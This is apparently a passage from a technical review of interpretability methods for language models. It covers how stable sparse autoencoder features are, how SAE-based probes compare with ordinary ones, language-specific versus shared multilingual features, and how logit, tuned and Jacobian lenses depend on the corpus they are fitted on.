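Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found features to be more stable. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and a feature from one SAE reappeared in another with an average probability of about 75%. This is compatible with the earlier figures because the dictionaries were smaller (about 16,000 features) and only the decoder directions had to match.

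Most of the features reappeared either almost always (stable) or almost never (unstable). Removing a set of stable features damaged both the rebuilt states and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also more likely to respond to spelling, with 39% of their labels mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable features.

Together, though, the unstable features of one SAE cover nearly the same region of the state space as those of another. This seems similar to how two square grids at different angles can cover the same sheet of paper without sharing a line. The states reliably vary within this region, but the training objective doesn't determine which directions to divide it into. The region is therefore a more dependable finding than any one feature inside it.

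### Tests against random features

Stability alone wouldn't show that the features are correct, since 96 SAEs could all be wrong in the same way. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial states from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active in each. They gave four types of SAE exactly 3,200 features and the correct number of active ones.

When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, with some directions much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, but the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that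 an SAE has found the true directions, and it is most likely to miss rare concepts.

The artificial states may be harder to take apart than real ones because the number of active directions is a fifth of the number of coordinates, which is only 100. The SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma used 80 to 320 active features for 2,304 coordinates, or 3% to 14%. Korznikov and colleagues argue instead that real states would be harder because their concepts are correlated.

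They also compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with versions in which part of the network stays random. This comparison plays the same role as selectivity does for probes. In one version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the ordinary ones, with explained variance of 0.79 versus 0.85 and label scores of 0.88 versus 0.90. They did at least as well on an editing test. This test swaps feature strengths between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, while still outputting French as the language spoken there.

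However, "near random" overstates how random these features are. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting value, so a soft-frozen feature has plenty of room to learn. The SAEs with fully fixed decoders are the stricter comparison. They did clearly worse, with an explained variance of 0.58 and editing scores of 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74, so learning the directions does help.

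But when the researchers used the best single feature to detect a concept such as the topic of a news article, fixed and learned directions both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will usually correlate with the concept. The fixed version's encoder could also still learn when each feature should be active. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

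### SAE features as inputs to a probe

If SAE features correspond to concepts, they should make good inputs for a classifier, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and passed the state at the last token through an SAE. Their SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared it with classifiers that used the state itself, including ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

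Picking the best result afterwards would have favoured whichever side had more methods to try, so the researchers chose a method for each task using validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They chose the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Including it did not improve performance when there were few training examples, very uneven classes or deliberately wrong labels. SAE probes were also often worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, as with the living room feature in French.

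An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can create one. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes in 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes instead used each feature's highest strength over the whole text, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

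SAEBench likewise reports that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. But individual SAE features are better units than individual coordinates of the state. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe restricted to raw coordinates scored 0.65, and every SAE scored well above that with the same number of features. A probe that can use the whole state does not need either kind of unit.

Peng and colleagues explain that SAE probes start at a disadvantage because the SAE computes its features from the state, so the features can't contain more information than the state and usually contain less. Their review also describes a 500-concept benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which logistic regression and plain prompting detected concepts better than an SAE. Prompting and finetuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability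 team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

### Concepts nobody named in advance

Peng and colleagues don't dispute these results, but argue that they all concern concepts the researcher already had in mind. If you know you're looking for basketball players, you can label some examples and train a probe. An SAE is more useful when you can't yet name the concept, because it can list candidates, which a probe can't do. You might want to know what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents after the first line of a poem. The features they cite from work on language models include "rabbit" and "something that ends in 'it'", which would suit Claude's couplet rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit".

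Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in two datasets by examining features. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one of the best features responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about style. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature kept flagging sentences labelled grammatical, many of which were in fact ungrammatical. A panel of three language models later gave a different label to 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences.

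The researchers count both cases against SAEs, because ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same problems. But they first found the problems with SAE features, and went back to logistic regression once they knew what to look for. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single grammar feature was also much more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because the regression had learned some of the labelling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that an SAE can separate several independent features, while a single classifier gives only one direction.

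The defence is more convincing for discoveries about texts than about models. If an SAE suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can check this on new headlines, whether or not the language model has a "protest" unit of its own. If an SAE suggests that a model represents "answer in Chinese", the label could be wrong, training the SAE with another seed might not produce the feature, and later layers might not use it. Only an intervention, such as removing the feature from the state, can test whether later layers use it.

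## Are sparse autoencoder features shared across languages?

An SAE might represent "flower", "fleur" and 花 with a single feature or with a separate feature for each language. To find out, researchers run a model on text in several languages and compare when each feature is active. They usually use translations of the same sentences, because otherwise a feature for football could seem specific to Spanish just because more of the Spanish texts were about football.

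### Three features in four languages

The table shows three invented features and the share of tokens on which each is active:

| Feature | English | French | Spanish | Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 36% | 2% | 1% | 0.43 |
| B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 1.39 |
| C | 3% | 20% | 16% | 1% | 1.00 |

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, use such rates in a method called SAE-LAPE. They divide a feature's rates by their total, so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

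> entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Feature A's rates become 0.025, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.025, which gives an entropy of 0.43. Feature B's rates are equal, which gives the highest possible entropy for four languages, 1.39. The method also assigns each feature to every language in which its rate is at least half its highest rate. A therefore belongs to French, C to French and Spanish, and B to all four languages.

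These rates don't take strength into account. Feature B could be active equally often in every language but five times as strong in English. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compare average strengths instead:

> ν = mean strength in one language − average of the mean strengths in the others

They rank the features by ν for each language and treat the top ones as language-specific. But a feature with a high ν isn't necessarily exclusive to that language. A feature with a mean strength of 10 in French and 8 in every other language has a ν of 2, so it ranks above a feature with a mean strength of 1.5 in French and 0 in the others.

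Neither measure shows what a feature represents. Feature B might respond to plural nouns or to commas. Removing or strengthening the feature shows whether the model uses it, and in which languages.

### Features that follow one language

Deng and colleagues ran 100 sentences in each of ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For most languages, the top feature in a layer had a much higher ν than the second-ranked one. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, feature 13788 activated strongly on Chinese and hardly at all on the other languages.

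Language-specific features respond to context as well as vocabulary. The researchers had GPT-4o write sentences that end in a noun, then swapped the noun for its equivalent in another language. When a French or Korean noun followed a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became stronger on that noun and the feature for the noun's own language became weaker. The change was larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

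The researchers also deleted the directions of a language's top two features and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Predictions got much worse in that language and usually changed little in the others. But in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, like feature C in the table. In some of those layers, deleting the French features also made Spanish predictions worse.

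In another test, the model had to continue a text in a different language. Deng and colleagues used an ordinary steering vector but added it only at tokens where the features of the original language were active. In 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, this succeeded more often than adding the vector at every token. For Spanish in Gemma 2 9B, success rose from 82% to 96%, while for Chinese in Gemma 2 2B it fell from 85% to 72%. The features only determine where the vector is added, so this result is better evidence that they detect a language than that they make the model produce it.

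Andrylie and colleagues searched Llama 3.2 1B for features specific to one of 15 languages. Their SAEs read the output of each feed-forward network instead of the residual stream. Of about two million features, 540 were specific to a single language, most of them in the middle and late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were also mostly in those layers, but features shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

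The count of 540 depends heavily on the selection rule, which kept only features active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. This rule would exclude a feature for a rare French verb form.

The rule also casts doubt on some of the labels. Two features specific to Korean are labelled as recognising King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But a feature active in 98% of Korean texts can't be limited to King Sejong, since few texts are likely to mention him. The label probably describes only the texts on which the feature activates most strongly.

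Weakening a language's features made the model worse mainly at predicting text in that language. Strengthening them had little effect on that language but could disrupt the others. English was an exception, perhaps because the model and the SAE had seen so much English that the English features were more specialised and less frequent.

The researchers also strengthened these features while the model wrote 100 texts per language without a prompt, which made the target language more likely to appear. When the model was writing Python code, it sometimes switched to German for the text the program would print but kept the code in English. Stronger steering produced more of the target language, but also more incoherent text.

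A simple language identifier also worked. It counts how often each language's features are active in a text and picks the language with the highest count. On Llama, it scored slightly below fastText, a standard text classifier. On Gemma 2, its results were also similar to fastText's overall, but weaker for some languages. The method can favour languages that have more features. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature's usefulness in a classifier doesn't establish what the original model computes.

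*LangFIR* (2026) found far fewer such features with a stricter filter, which removes any feature that is also active on random tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, typically fewer than five features per language remained, and English had the fewest. The study suggests that general concepts are entangled with English, so an SAE can't easily isolate features for English alone. The filter may also lower the English count. If the random tokens come from the model's vocabulary, many of them are pieces of English words and could activate the features that identify English.

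### Grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared features instead. They used Llama-3-8B, trained mainly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a linear probe on states from layer 16. They estimated how much each SAE feature influenced each probe and kept the 32 most influential.

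For the same concept, these sets overlapped by up to 50% across languages. The overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, so at 50%, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was mostly similar in Llama and Aya, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training data to develop shared grammatical features.

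Removing all features that were influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy on Llama to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%. The probes therefore depend mostly on a fairly small set of features that many languages share. This doesn't show that the model depends on them too, because the researchers measured only the probes' answers.

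Brinkmann and colleagues had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one shared feature to a multiple of the highest strength they had observed. They used the probes to check whether, for example, the translation had changed from singular to plural. Setting one feature was often enough to produce the intended change, though not for some concepts, and the other grammatical properties rarely changed. Very high strengths sometimes made the model write nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a probe affected the model's writing much less.

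### The opposite of "small"

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the meaning shared across the three languages through to the output. They used transcoders, which are related to SAEs but approximate a model's layers, to trace how features in one layer influence features in later ones.

In all three languages, the model combines the operation (find the opposite), the word it applies to (small) and the language of the answer. Of 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only ten appeared in all three simplified diagrams of the most influential features, so the processes are similar but not identical.

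The researchers could change each part separately:

| Features replaced | Replacement | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "opposite" | "synonym", from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "small" | "hot", from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| the prompt's language | another language | the opposite of "small" in that other language |

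The first two changes are strong evidence for shared meaning, because features taken from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. But replacing the operation required about six times the features' normal strength, so these features probably aren't the whole mechanism. The transcoders also can't explain why the model attends to particular tokens, which matters in this example.

To see whether this sharing is common, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and lower in the early and late layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, particularly for languages with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese.

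English still has a privileged path to the output. The shared features for saying "large" act more strongly and directly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their translations, which depend more on additional features for saying the word in that language. English is like a default in that the features that recognise an English quotation mark don't promote "large" much themselves, but suppress other features that would suppress it.

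### How both findings can be true

When Claude answers in French, features for "opposite", "small" and French can all be active at once. The first two can be shared with other languages, but the third is not. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* reaches a similar conclusion by studying individual neurons in models that switch language by mistake. It describes two interacting processes, one that maintains the target language and one that represents meaning.

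Each study's method also tends to pick out the kind of feature it was designed to find. Brinkmann and colleagues' probe for French plurals compares French sentences with other French sentences, so the search would miss a feature that is equally active on all French text. SAE-LAPE counts a feature as language-specific only if its activation rate in every other language is less than half its highest rate, which excludes most shared meanings. The results therefore don't show what proportion of a model's features are shared across languages.

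The selection rules may also explain why Andrylie and colleagues found widely shared features in early layers, whereas Claude's early features were mostly specific to a language. Many early features probably respond to particular words. SAE-LAPE leaves these out because few words make up more than 10% of a text, but the Claude comparison includes every feature that was active anywhere in a paragraph.

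*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* also trained models on different proportions of English and other languages. It found that multilingual models form shared representations and process equivalent questions through similar circuits, and that late components specific to each language then turn the result into the target language.

### What an English-trained SAE can miss

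An SAE trained mainly on English may have few features for other languages. It can also make the model's representations of different languages look more alike than they are. Suppose the model represents an English plural as (1, 0) and a Turkish plural as (0.8, 0.6). An SAE that has learned only the English direction activates the same feature on both, at strengths of 1 and 0.8. The remaining (0, 0.6) of the Turkish state becomes reconstruction error. The feature looks shared, although the two directions are 37 degrees apart.

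This matters for Brinkmann and colleagues' results because they trained their SAEs on the Pile, which is mostly English. They checked that the SAEs reconstructed states well in other languages, which makes a large error less likely. The overlap they found between languages could still be partly due to the SAEs. The similar results for Llama and Aya don't rule this out, because they trained both SAEs on the same text.

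For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared SAEs trained only on English Wikipedia with SAEs of the same design trained for the same number of steps on equal amounts of text in 21 languages. To steer towards a language, the researchers took the difference between that language's average feature strengths and those of the other languages, and added it while the model translated or summarised English text.

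With Gemma, the multilingual SAEs produced the intended language more reliably and gave better translations and summaries. The improvements for Llama were smaller and mostly in quality. The languages used to train an SAE therefore affect how useful its features are, even when the model stays the same. But the study compared steering and didn't count the features that languages share, so it doesn't show how much the overlap Brinkmann and colleagues found would change with a multilingual SAE.

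The SAEs may also have had too little training to support a firm conclusion. The study reports 2.1 billion training tokens, but its 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens come to only 123 million, or about six million per language if divided equally.

The same study found that languages were harder to tell apart from the features of Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, than from the model's hidden states. The SAEs had evidently lost some of the differences between languages that the model represents. This may be due to their English-heavy training data, their design or both. A missing feature for Maltese or Tibetan would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the language.

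Weak feature activations are just as hard to interpret. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) found in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* that features in Gemma-2-2B activated up to 26% less strongly on languages with less training data, such as Malayalam and Hindi, than on those with more. But they chose English phrases that strongly activate each feature and then machine-translated them. Translations of phrases selected this way are likely to activate the features less strongly than the originals, and poor translations would weaken the activations further.

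Sin and colleagues also finetuned the model so that its features would respond to other languages more like they do to English. In one layer, activations for Malayalam rose by 88%, but accuracy on a science benchmark rose by only 1.4 percentage points. Malayalam had been 27 points behind English before finetuning. Differences in activation strength therefore seem to explain little of the accuracy gap, at least on this test.

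### English labels

Feature labels are usually in English, even when the feature also responds to other languages. A labeller who sees only English texts might call a feature "the word 'flower'" when it is just as active on "fleur" and a 花. A label can also sound independent of language when the feature is not, as with the "mentions of living rooms" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, which didn't respond to the French phrase. Testing the feature on translations can reveal both mistakes. Brinkmann and colleagues add that models may use concepts that differ from human ones, so even a label that fits in several languages can be a poor guide to when the feature will be active.

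### A feature and a logit lens reading

A feature can represent the same meaning in several languages, but the logit lens returns tokens, and most tokens belong to particular languages. The invented SAE's "flower" feature could be equally active on "fleur" and 花, and the lens would still rank the English word first, as it does for the invented model's middle state. Similarly, Claude's features for saying "large" are active in several languages but have their strongest direct effect on English words.

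A feature specific to another language can also look English through the logit lens, so one active almost only on Korean text could appear as an English word. Andrylie and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to their language-specific features and found that those from earlier layers often mapped to generic tokens, in English or a mixture of languages. Only deeper features increasingly mapped to tokens of their own language.

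A shared "flower" feature, like the averaged concepts and the shared probe directions, is compatible with an English pivot. The grammatical gender feature that Brinkmann and colleagues found in 15 languages is better evidence that the model can represent something common to several languages without passing through English words. English marks gender on pronouns such as "he" and "she" but not on ordinary nouns or adjectives, so translating a French adjective into English would usually lose the distinction.

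## Does a trained lens report the same language as the logit lens?

The logit lens assumes that intermediate states use roughly the same coordinates as the final state, an assumption that is less accurate in earlier layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied several lenses to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below 58% of the network's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

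A trained lens is meant to correct for this with a map estimated from a corpus, and the choice of corpus affects which language the lens shows.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It has a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer j:

> p = softmax( W_U norm( A_j h(i, j) + b_j ) )

A researcher keeps the model's weights fixed, runs the model on the corpus, and adjusts A and b until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones at the same position.

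The training therefore rewards the lens for predicting the final answer, whether or not the model has reached it by that layer. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and mostly missed the intermediate step, "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector. That vector is the same for every input, so the lens was hardly reading the state in those layers.

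Wendler and colleagues decided against the tuned lens in their study of Llama-2 for a related reason. The model's final answer to the flower prompt is 花. A lens trained to match such answers would learn to map the middle state to 花 even if that state pointed towards "flower", which would hide the English signal they were looking for.

A comparison on Claude suggests that a tuned lens can erase English that the logit lens shows. When the prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the logit lens showed "big" or "large" before the Chinese answer, but the tuned lens showed the Chinese answer with no English before it. The direction of this bias probably depends on the corpus used to train the lens, though. A tuned lens fitted only on English text would rarely have a Chinese word as its target, so it might add English instead of erasing it.

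### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a middle state would change the final state, without being trained to predict anything. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. For example, the entry in row 2, column 5 is the change in the final state's second coordinate per unit of change in the middle state's fifth.

The Jacobian differs from one text to the next, because later layers do different things with the same information in different contexts. The researchers therefore average it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from a distribution similar to a model's pretraining data:

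> J_j = average of ∂h(i′, m) / ∂h(i, j), over texts, positions i and positions i′ ≥ i
> p = softmax( W_U norm( J_j h(i, j) ) )

Here m is the last layer. If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Since i′ can be a later position than i, the top tokens are words that the state would typically make the model more likely to output, either now or later.

The researchers compared the Jacobian, tuned and logit lenses on six sets of prompts that each require a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars", that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts most often and the tuned lens least often. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was large on the multilingual prompts. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token and the Jacobian lens was the worst, so a lens that predicts the output well can be poor at recovering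 the intermediate steps.

The Jacobian lens can also miss words that are in the prompt. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested a Jacobian lens fitted on English Wikipedia text with Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. The lens showed answers a layer or two earlier than the logit lens, and from layer 1 it ranked a country's name first or second at the country's own token. But when the prompt asked for a word's antonym or French translation, the lens ranked that word only about 200th at its own token at layer 4.

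Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over contexts keeps a word's consistent effects, and a word like "flat", with 24 senses, has few. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the state lacks it.

### One state, two languages

"On average" here means over the chosen corpus. He and colleagues changed only the language of that corpus, fitting one Jacobian lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones. They then used both lenses to read identical states from the last position of 80 prompts. They call the dependence of the readings on the fitting text "corpus conditionality".

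One Chinese prompt gives Beijing as the capital of China and ends with "the capital of the UK is" for the model to complete. Applied to the same layer 26 vector from Qwen3.5-9B, the English-fitted lens ranks "London" first, while the Chinese-fitted lens ranks 伦敦 (London) first.

The table shows how often two lenses had different top tokens. He and colleagues read layers 21, 24, 26 and 29 of Qwen3.5-9B and layers 22, 26, 28 and 31 of Ministral-3-8B. The ridge lens is related to the tuned lens and also uses a linear map learned from text.

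| Model | Lenses compared | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | English and Chinese Jacobian | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen | English and German Jacobian | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese ridge | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen | English Jacobian and English ridge | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| Ministral | English and Chinese Jacobian | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
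| Ministral | two English Jacobian | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral | two Chinese Jacobian | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

In the control, shown in the last two rows, refitting a lens on different texts in the same language changed the top token for at most 10% of prompts, so the much larger disagreement between English and Chinese isn't just due to which texts the researchers drew. They had only one fit per language for Qwen, but using 300 texts instead of 100 gave similar rates. The effect doesn't depend on a change of script either, since German shares an alphabet with English and the researchers excluded words that look alike in both.

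The type of lens also matters. An English-fitted Jacobian lens and an English-fitted ridge lens disagreed on 49% to 92% of prompts, about as often as lenses fitted on different languages did.

Two lenses can show different top tokens in the same language, such as "London" and "Britain", so He and colleagues also checked which script was most common among each lens's top tokens across the four layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script was Latin for the English-fitted lens and Chinese for the Chinese-fitted one. Control prompts whose answers look the same in both languages, such as digits, showed no such split. The split was less common with 300 texts, so it might be rarer still with the 1,000 that Gurnee and colleagues used.

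### How the corpus can choose the word

The invented two-word model shows how this might happen. In its middle state, (0, 3, 4), the second coordinate holds the concept of a flower.

In English text, a model that has the concept of a flower in mind usually goes on to write "flower". Suppose that, averaged over English text, the later layers turn each unit of the concept coordinate into (−0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction of the English word. Averaged over Chinese text, they turn it into (0.8, 0.6, 0), the direction of 花. To keep the example simple, the other two coordinates have no average effect. The two lenses then read the same state as follows:

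> English-fitted: J h = 3 × (−0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−1.8, 2.4, 0), so flower = 3 and 花 = 0
> Chinese-fitted: J h = 3 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (2.4, 1.8, 0), so flower = 0 and 花 = 3

Each lens assigns 95% of the probability to the word in its own language, although the state's language coordinate is zero. Both lenses identify the concept correctly, but the language comes from the corpus.

Gurnee and colleagues varied their corpus. With just ten texts, the Jacobian lens beat the other two at recovering intermediate concepts, and restricting the kind of text brought no meaningful improvement. But that test measures how reliably a lens recovers a concept, and two lenses could do this equally well while reporting the concepts in different languages.

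### The features behind two different words

He and colleagues offer a partial remedy called Sparse Readout Prism, which explains a token's score by features that several tokens can share. They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on hidden states, so each token's row becomes a weighted sum of a few features. A feature's contribution to a token's score is then

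> (weight of the feature in the token's row) × (how far the state points along the feature)

where the state is the one the lens passes to the unembedding matrix. The contributions, a term common to all tokens and a reconstruction error add up exactly to the score.

Breaking a logit lens score difference into feature contributions can separate meanings that share a token. Given "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". It uses the same unembedding row for "bug" when the word means an insect, but here the largest contributions come from features for software defects. The contributions add up to 20.43. Across six models, the features alone reproduced 72% to 81% of such score differences with the right sign and an error of less than half the difference. This was 9 to 17 percentage points better than the best of six simpler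 methods.

The dictionary doesn't depend on the text used to fit the lens, so we can use it to compare lenses. In the London example, the same feature contributes most to "London" under the English-fitted lens and to 伦敦 under the Chinese-fitted one. Across all readings where the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both tokens in 44% of cases for Qwen and 60% to 61% for Ministral.

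The overlap goes beyond the largest feature. He and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the full lists of contributions, including the readings where the lenses agreed. The similarity averaged about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses on the same prompt, but less than 0.10 between different concepts from the same kind of task. The shared features therefore seem to be specific to the concept, rather than just features for capital letters or leading spaces.

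However, refits within a language reached 0.98 to 0.99 on Ministral. The corpus still affects the contributions because the method analyses the state only after the lens has transformed it.

The 44% could understate how much two readings have in common. For example, the invented model could have one feature for the flower concept, one for English and one for Chinese. Under the English-fitted lens, the concept feature would contribute 1.92 of the 3 points for "flower" and the English feature 1.08. Under the Chinese-fitted lens, the concept feature would contribute 1.08 of the 3 points for 花 and the Chinese feature 1.92. The feature that contributes most differs between the lenses, so this pair would count as a mismatch even though the concept feature supports both words.

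A feature shared by the two lenses' top-ranked words is good evidence that the lenses agree on the content, but it doesn't show that the state is neutral between English and Chinese. "London" and 伦敦 mean the same thing, so their unembedding rows probably share features whatever state the lens reads.

The dictionary may have an English bias of its own. Training draws half of its rows by how often each token ranks highly on English passages and gives extra weight to the top-ranked tokens on those passages, which could leave Chinese rows less accurately described. Individual features also vary with the training seed, as they do in ordinary sparse autoencoders. The method explains the lens's score, not the model's behaviour, and He and colleagues leave it to future patching experiments to test whether the model uses the shared features.

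### Does Claude think in English?

The example He and colleagues dispute uses the same Chinese question about the opposite of 小, "small". Claude answers 大, "big". In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens shows "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. Gurnee and colleagues write that this suggests the model "in some sense 'thinks in English' in its intermediate layers" and separately represents the language it should answer in.

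The words a trained lens shows can depend on the text it was fitted on, which weakens the evidence from the reading. A Jacobian lens fitted on Chinese text might have shown only 大 for the same states. He and colleagues tested Qwen and Ministral, so they haven't shown that this would happen in Claude. They also compared single-language corpora, whereas text that resembles pretraining data may contain several languages. But their results show that English words from one trained lens can't establish the language of the computation.

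Two other results support the claim. The plain logit lens also showed "big" or "large" in Claude on this kind of prompt, and it isn't fitted to a corpus that could have added the English. The researchers also intervened on the middle layer, where each token's direction is its unembedding row multiplied by J. They measured how much of the state lay along the directions for "big" and "bigger", swapped those amounts with the amounts for "long" and "longer", and left the rest of the state unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 大 to 长, "long".

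The model therefore uses something in those directions to choose its Chinese answer. A lens reading can't show that. It's less clear that the directions are English. In the invented model, the English-fitted lens gives "flower" the direction (0, 1, 0), and the Chinese-fitted lens gives 花 the same direction, so an exchange along the "flower" direction would be the same operation as an exchange along the 花 direction.

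Real directions won't match exactly, but a researcher could check how close they are by fitting a second lens on Chinese text and comparing its direction for 大 with the first lens's direction for "big". If the two nearly match, "English" is just a label for the direction. If they differ, and an exchange works much better along the English-fitted direction, the claim that Claude uses English here becomes more convincing.

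Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues makes it less clear what the word "Chinese" in the readout does. They gave Claude passages in a language such as Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name the language, Claude then said French, and when asked for the word for "hello" in that language, it answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout in all of these tasks, so the name of a language can appear in the lens without controlling the language the model writes in. The experiment covered only eight passages and didn't include the antonym question, where the name may have more effect.

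"Thinks in English" also describes only a small part of the state. The strongest token directions together accounted for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's states beyond what random directions would explain. But on factual questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping only the part of a concept that lay along token directions changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. The lens therefore seems to find information that Claude uses for this kind of reasoning, but it misses most of the state, which could be in any language or none.

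The tests on Gemma suggest that such exchanges don't always work. Zahedi and colleagues replaced the word in the question, for example "undue" with "rural", to see whether the model would give the new word's antonym. Exchanges along either lens's directions succeeded in at most 7% of antonym and translation questions. Copying the whole state of the new word from another prompt succeeded in 80% to 88%, so the state contained the necessary information but the lenses' directions didn't capture it. For countries and their capitals, exchanges along the Jacobian lens's directions worked 73% of the time. These tests don't directly replicate the Chinese example, because the prompts were in English, the model was much smaller, and the researchers changed the word in the question at one position, not the unspoken answer at every position.

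### What carries over to the logit lens

The logit lens isn't fitted to a corpus, so the results of He and colleagues don't apply to it directly. Two researchers who apply it to the same state get the same ranking. The earlier logit-lens findings of English in Llama-2 therefore can't come from a badly chosen lens corpus.

But the logit lens also ranks tokens, so even if a state contains only the idea of London, either "London" or 伦敦 will come first. As in the invented model, which one does depends on the unembedding rows. The model learned those rows in pretraining, which for Llama-2 was mostly in English. English text could therefore influence the result through the model's weights, even with no corpus to fit the lens.

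Leaving out the correction is also a choice. It makes little difference in Claude's last few layers, where all three lenses converge on the next token, but the lenses differ in the middle layers, where the English words appear.

Refitting a trained lens on text in another language is a useful check. If a lens fitted only on Chinese still showed English words for a Chinese prompt, its corpus would be an unlikely reason. But refitting is slow. He and colleagues took about 11 hours to fit a Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts with one graphics processor, and they estimate about 110 hours for 1,000.

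## Do the tools agree when they read the same multilingual states?

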